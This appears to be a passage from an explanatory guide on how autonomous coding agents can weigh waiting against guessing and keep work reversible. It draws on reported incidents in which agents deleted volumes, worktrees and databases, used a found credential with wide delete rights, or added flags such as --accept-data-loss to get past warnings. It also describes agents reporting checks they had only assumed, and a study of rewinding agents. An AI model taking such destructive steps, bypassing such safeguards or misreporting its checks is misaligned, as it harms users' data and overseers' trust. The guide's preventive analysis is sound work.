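The reversible version is clearly the best option here. With these figures, waiting would be better than guessing only if the chance of error were above 30% (3 / 10). If the chance of error were below about 2.8% (0.25 / 9), the reversible version wouldn't be worth the extra quarter of an hour, and the agent should guess.

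The answer changes when a mistake could destroy something valuable. Suppose the agent wants to delete a database table that looks unused, but there is a 2% chance that the team still needs the data, which would take 1,000 hours to recreate. Deleting the table now would lose an average of 20 hours (2% × 1,000), while waiting still loses only 3, so the agent should wait even though it is 98% sure. It should wait unless the chance of error is below 0.3% (3 / 1,000).

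The agent could instead copy the table before deleting it. If that takes half an hour, and restoring the copy takes two hours, the expected time lost is only 0.54 hours (0.5 + 2% × 2). But this assumes the copy will be usable when somebody needs it. If more than about one copy in eight were unusable, waiting would be better.

Waiting can also waste less than the full three hours. If nothing else depends on the deletion, the agent can leave that step for a person and finish the rest of the work. And averaging equates a rare disaster with many small delays, which may not suit a small company that couldn't survive losing its data. Both are reasons to wait more often than the simple calculation implies.

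### The weak point of the calculation

The calculation needs a sound estimate of the chance of error, which an agent won't have if it hasn't noticed a gap in its knowledge. Suppose the agent puts the chance that the team needs the table at 0.1% when it is really 2%. It will calculate an expected loss of 1 hour from guessing and 3 hours from waiting, and delete the table. The agent at PocketOS said it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, so more careful arithmetic would have led it to the same mistake.

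One remedy is a rule that depends on the action instead of the agent's confidence. For example, the rule could require an agent to make a copy or wait for approval before deleting anything it didn't create in the current session. This would have covered the volume at PocketOS. It would also have covered Craig's mirror if an earlier session had created it, although copying the mirror alone wouldn't have saved the live files. The rule might not have helped in July, because an agent can't apply it to a command it doesn't recognise as a deletion.

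Protections that people set up beforehand work even when the agent doesn't suspect a mistake. If the agent works on a branch, the team can easily discard the `parse_date` change, provided somebody notices the problem before the merge. A database account without permission to delete tables blocks a deletion whether the agent was careless or misunderstood the command.

### What makes work reversible?

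Branches protect only what is in Git, so they can't undo actions such as sending an email. Separate working copies protect a developer's unfinished edits, but an agent that can delete one copy can usually delete them all. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes asking Claude Code to remove one old working copy. Within thirty seconds, the agent had deleted all 29 active ones, including every uncommitted change in them. Gaubert had approved its suggested clean-up without looking at it closely.

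**Snapshots and backups** can restore files and databases, but only if the accident doesn't destroy them too. Railway stored customer-visible backups in the same volume as the data. Craig's Git history was in the project folder that the script emptied. A backup is much safer in an account the agent has no credentials for. A copy on GitHub also helps, though an agent with permission to overwrite branches there could damage it.

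**Delayed deletion** gives people time to notice a mistake. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through the API. In a later support thread, a user kept repeating deletions, thinking they had failed because the volumes were still listed (meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*). Railway explained that the volumes were in the waiting period and that it had emailed a link for restoring them. The email is useful because it reaches a person even when the agent reports nothing. The waiting period may still be too short for unattended work, since a deletion on a Friday afternoon, like the one at PocketOS, would become final on Sunday afternoon.

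**Restricted credentials** prevent an action instead of undoing it. The restrictions have to apply to every credential the agent can find, including those its user didn't mean to give it. PocketOS had created its token only for managing web addresses, but the token could delete any volume, and it was in a file the agent could read. Railway also offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools and access only to the projects a user selects. An agent using this connection could still "go rogue" if it found a more powerful token in a file, although Abdelwahab writes that the connection makes this impossible.

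Warnings are a poor substitute for any of these. Madden points out that when a warning blocks an unattended command, the error message often includes the option that turns the warning off, such as `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to make the command succeed may add it. Prisma 8 instead refuses the command and lists exactly what the command would destroy. This is better because the agent can accept only the losses on that list, but it can still accept them.

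Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to the owner. At night, the agent would then have to wait before taking a dangerous step, which is the better choice based on the cost comparison.

#### Rewinding an agent with AgentRewind

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that lets an agent undo its own work and try again. It rewinds the agent's conversation together with its files:

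1. Each time the model is about to choose its next step, AgentRewind records the conversation and the state of the project folder. It keeps the file snapshots in a separate Git repository outside that folder.
2. If the agent decides that its current approach is failing, it asks for a list of earlier points and picks one.
3. It writes a note about what it tried and what it learned.
4. AgentRewind restores the files and the conversation to the chosen point, adds the note, and lets the agent continue from there.

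The researchers tested this on 82 long engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever an agent submitted its work, a program reported the first requirement the work didn't meet. The table shows the share of tasks completed with each of four ways of responding to that feedback.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again from the beginning, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
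| Continue, with a second model approving every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With the smaller model, AgentRewind's lead over starting again could be due to chance. Approval by a second model did poorly with GPT-5.4, which shows how much harm needless blocking can do. But the reviewer was a small model, so this result is only weak evidence about products such as Claude Code's auto mode.

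In one task, the agent had to repair an astronomy library and make a catalogue of image files, six of which were deliberately faulty and had to stay that way. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent without AgentRewind later made new faulty files that didn't match the originals. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before it ran the program, kept its repairs to the library and used the right setting.

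Rewinding only part of the state made things worse. When AgentRewind restored the conversation but not the files, GPT-5.4 completed 43.9% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% without rewinding. The files then contained some changes that the agent had no memory of, apart from what was in its note.

AgentRewind can't undo anything outside the project folder, such as a request to another company's service or a change to a database that runs elsewhere, so it couldn't have restored PocketOS's volume or the July database. It might have restored Craig's live files if they were inside the folder it was recording. But it doesn't copy a Git history stored at the top level of that folder, so Craig could still have lost that history.

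Rewinding also depends on the agent getting feedback that its work is wrong. In the experiment, the hidden checks provided this feedback after every submission. An agent working overnight usually has only the project's tests and its own, and if those tests contain the same mistake as its work, it has no reason to rewind.

Some tasks include steps that no later command can reverse, so the order of the work matters. In another of Zhuang and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to remove leaked passwords from a repository's history and recover coworkers' work from deleted branches. Purging the old history first would permanently destroy that work. An agent that leaves irreversible steps until last has more time to discover a problem, and by then somebody may be awake to approve them.

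### What do Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do?

Both companies address this situation in their published documents on how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time in long autonomous tasks. It wants Claude to look for ways around this, such as finding a way to ask someone a question or making its choices clear and reversible, and to keep working in the meantime. But it asks for special caution with potentially destructive actions. Anthropic thinks the moment just before such an action is when a pause is most likely to be worth the lost time.

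The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely more on a "scope of autonomy", a set of limits that the user and the model agree on beforehand. These limits cover what the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it has to stop and get renewed approval. Within them, the model should choose methods that disrupt little and are easy to reverse, for example by copying a folder before running a command whose effects are unclear.

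The two companies give similar advice on unanswered questions. OpenAI also wants the model to weigh possible damage against the drawbacks of interrupting a long task and, if possible, to ask its question while continuing with work that keeps other options open. For unclear requests in general, it prefers that the model make an attempt and state its assumptions, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm.

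This advice largely agrees with the cost comparison and has the same weakness. A model can pause before a destructive action only if it recognises that the action is destructive, which Opus 5 may have failed to do in July. OpenAI's agreed limits could help, since a user can rule out any contact with the live database before the work starts. But the user has to think of that, and a limit that exists only as text works only if the model obeys it.

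### What should the agent report at the end?

An agent that had to make choices alone can at least make them easy to correct. Its closing report should list the assumptions it made, the alternatives it rejected and the questions it left open. It should also mention anything that nobody can undo. For the late-parcel feature, a useful report might contain the following:

| Item | What the agent writes |
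|---|---|
| Assumption | "I counted a parcel as late two calendar days after its promised date. You can change this in the settings file." |
| Evidence | "I found no definition in the code, the tests or the open issues. Refunds have a two-day limit, but that may be unrelated." |
| Rejected alternative | "I didn't count working days, because the shop has no list of public holidays." |
| Open question | "Should we email customers who have already complained?" |
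| Side effects | "None. The feature is switched off and has sent no emails." |

A developer can check these five items in a minute or two. The agent should start with the assumptions that would cause the most trouble if they were wrong, because a tired reader may stop early. It should also give each one's location in the code so the developer can correct it without searching.

The agent's report should separate what the agent checked from what it only believes. "This test also failed before my changes" is misleading unless the agent ran the test on the original code. In most of the FeatureArc cases where an agent made such a claim, it had only assumed so. In the task with the leaked passwords, Zhuang and colleagues required the agent's hand-off report to include the checks it had run to confirm that the repository was clean.

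If something has gone wrong, the agent should report it immediately, not at the end. Abdelwahab writes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make it worse. In the July and September cases, the agents did stop and tell their users what they had done, but only after the damage. At that point, an exact record is more useful than an apology. Craig's script had logged its deletions, so Craig could work out how many of the missing files came from the live project.

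An agent can't report an assumption it doesn't know it is making, but it can report what it built on, whether or not it had doubts. An agent that had no reason to suspect `parse_date` could still write "I extended `parse_date` and added two new uses of it" near the top of its pull request. A colleague who was at Monday's meeting could spot the problem from that line alone.
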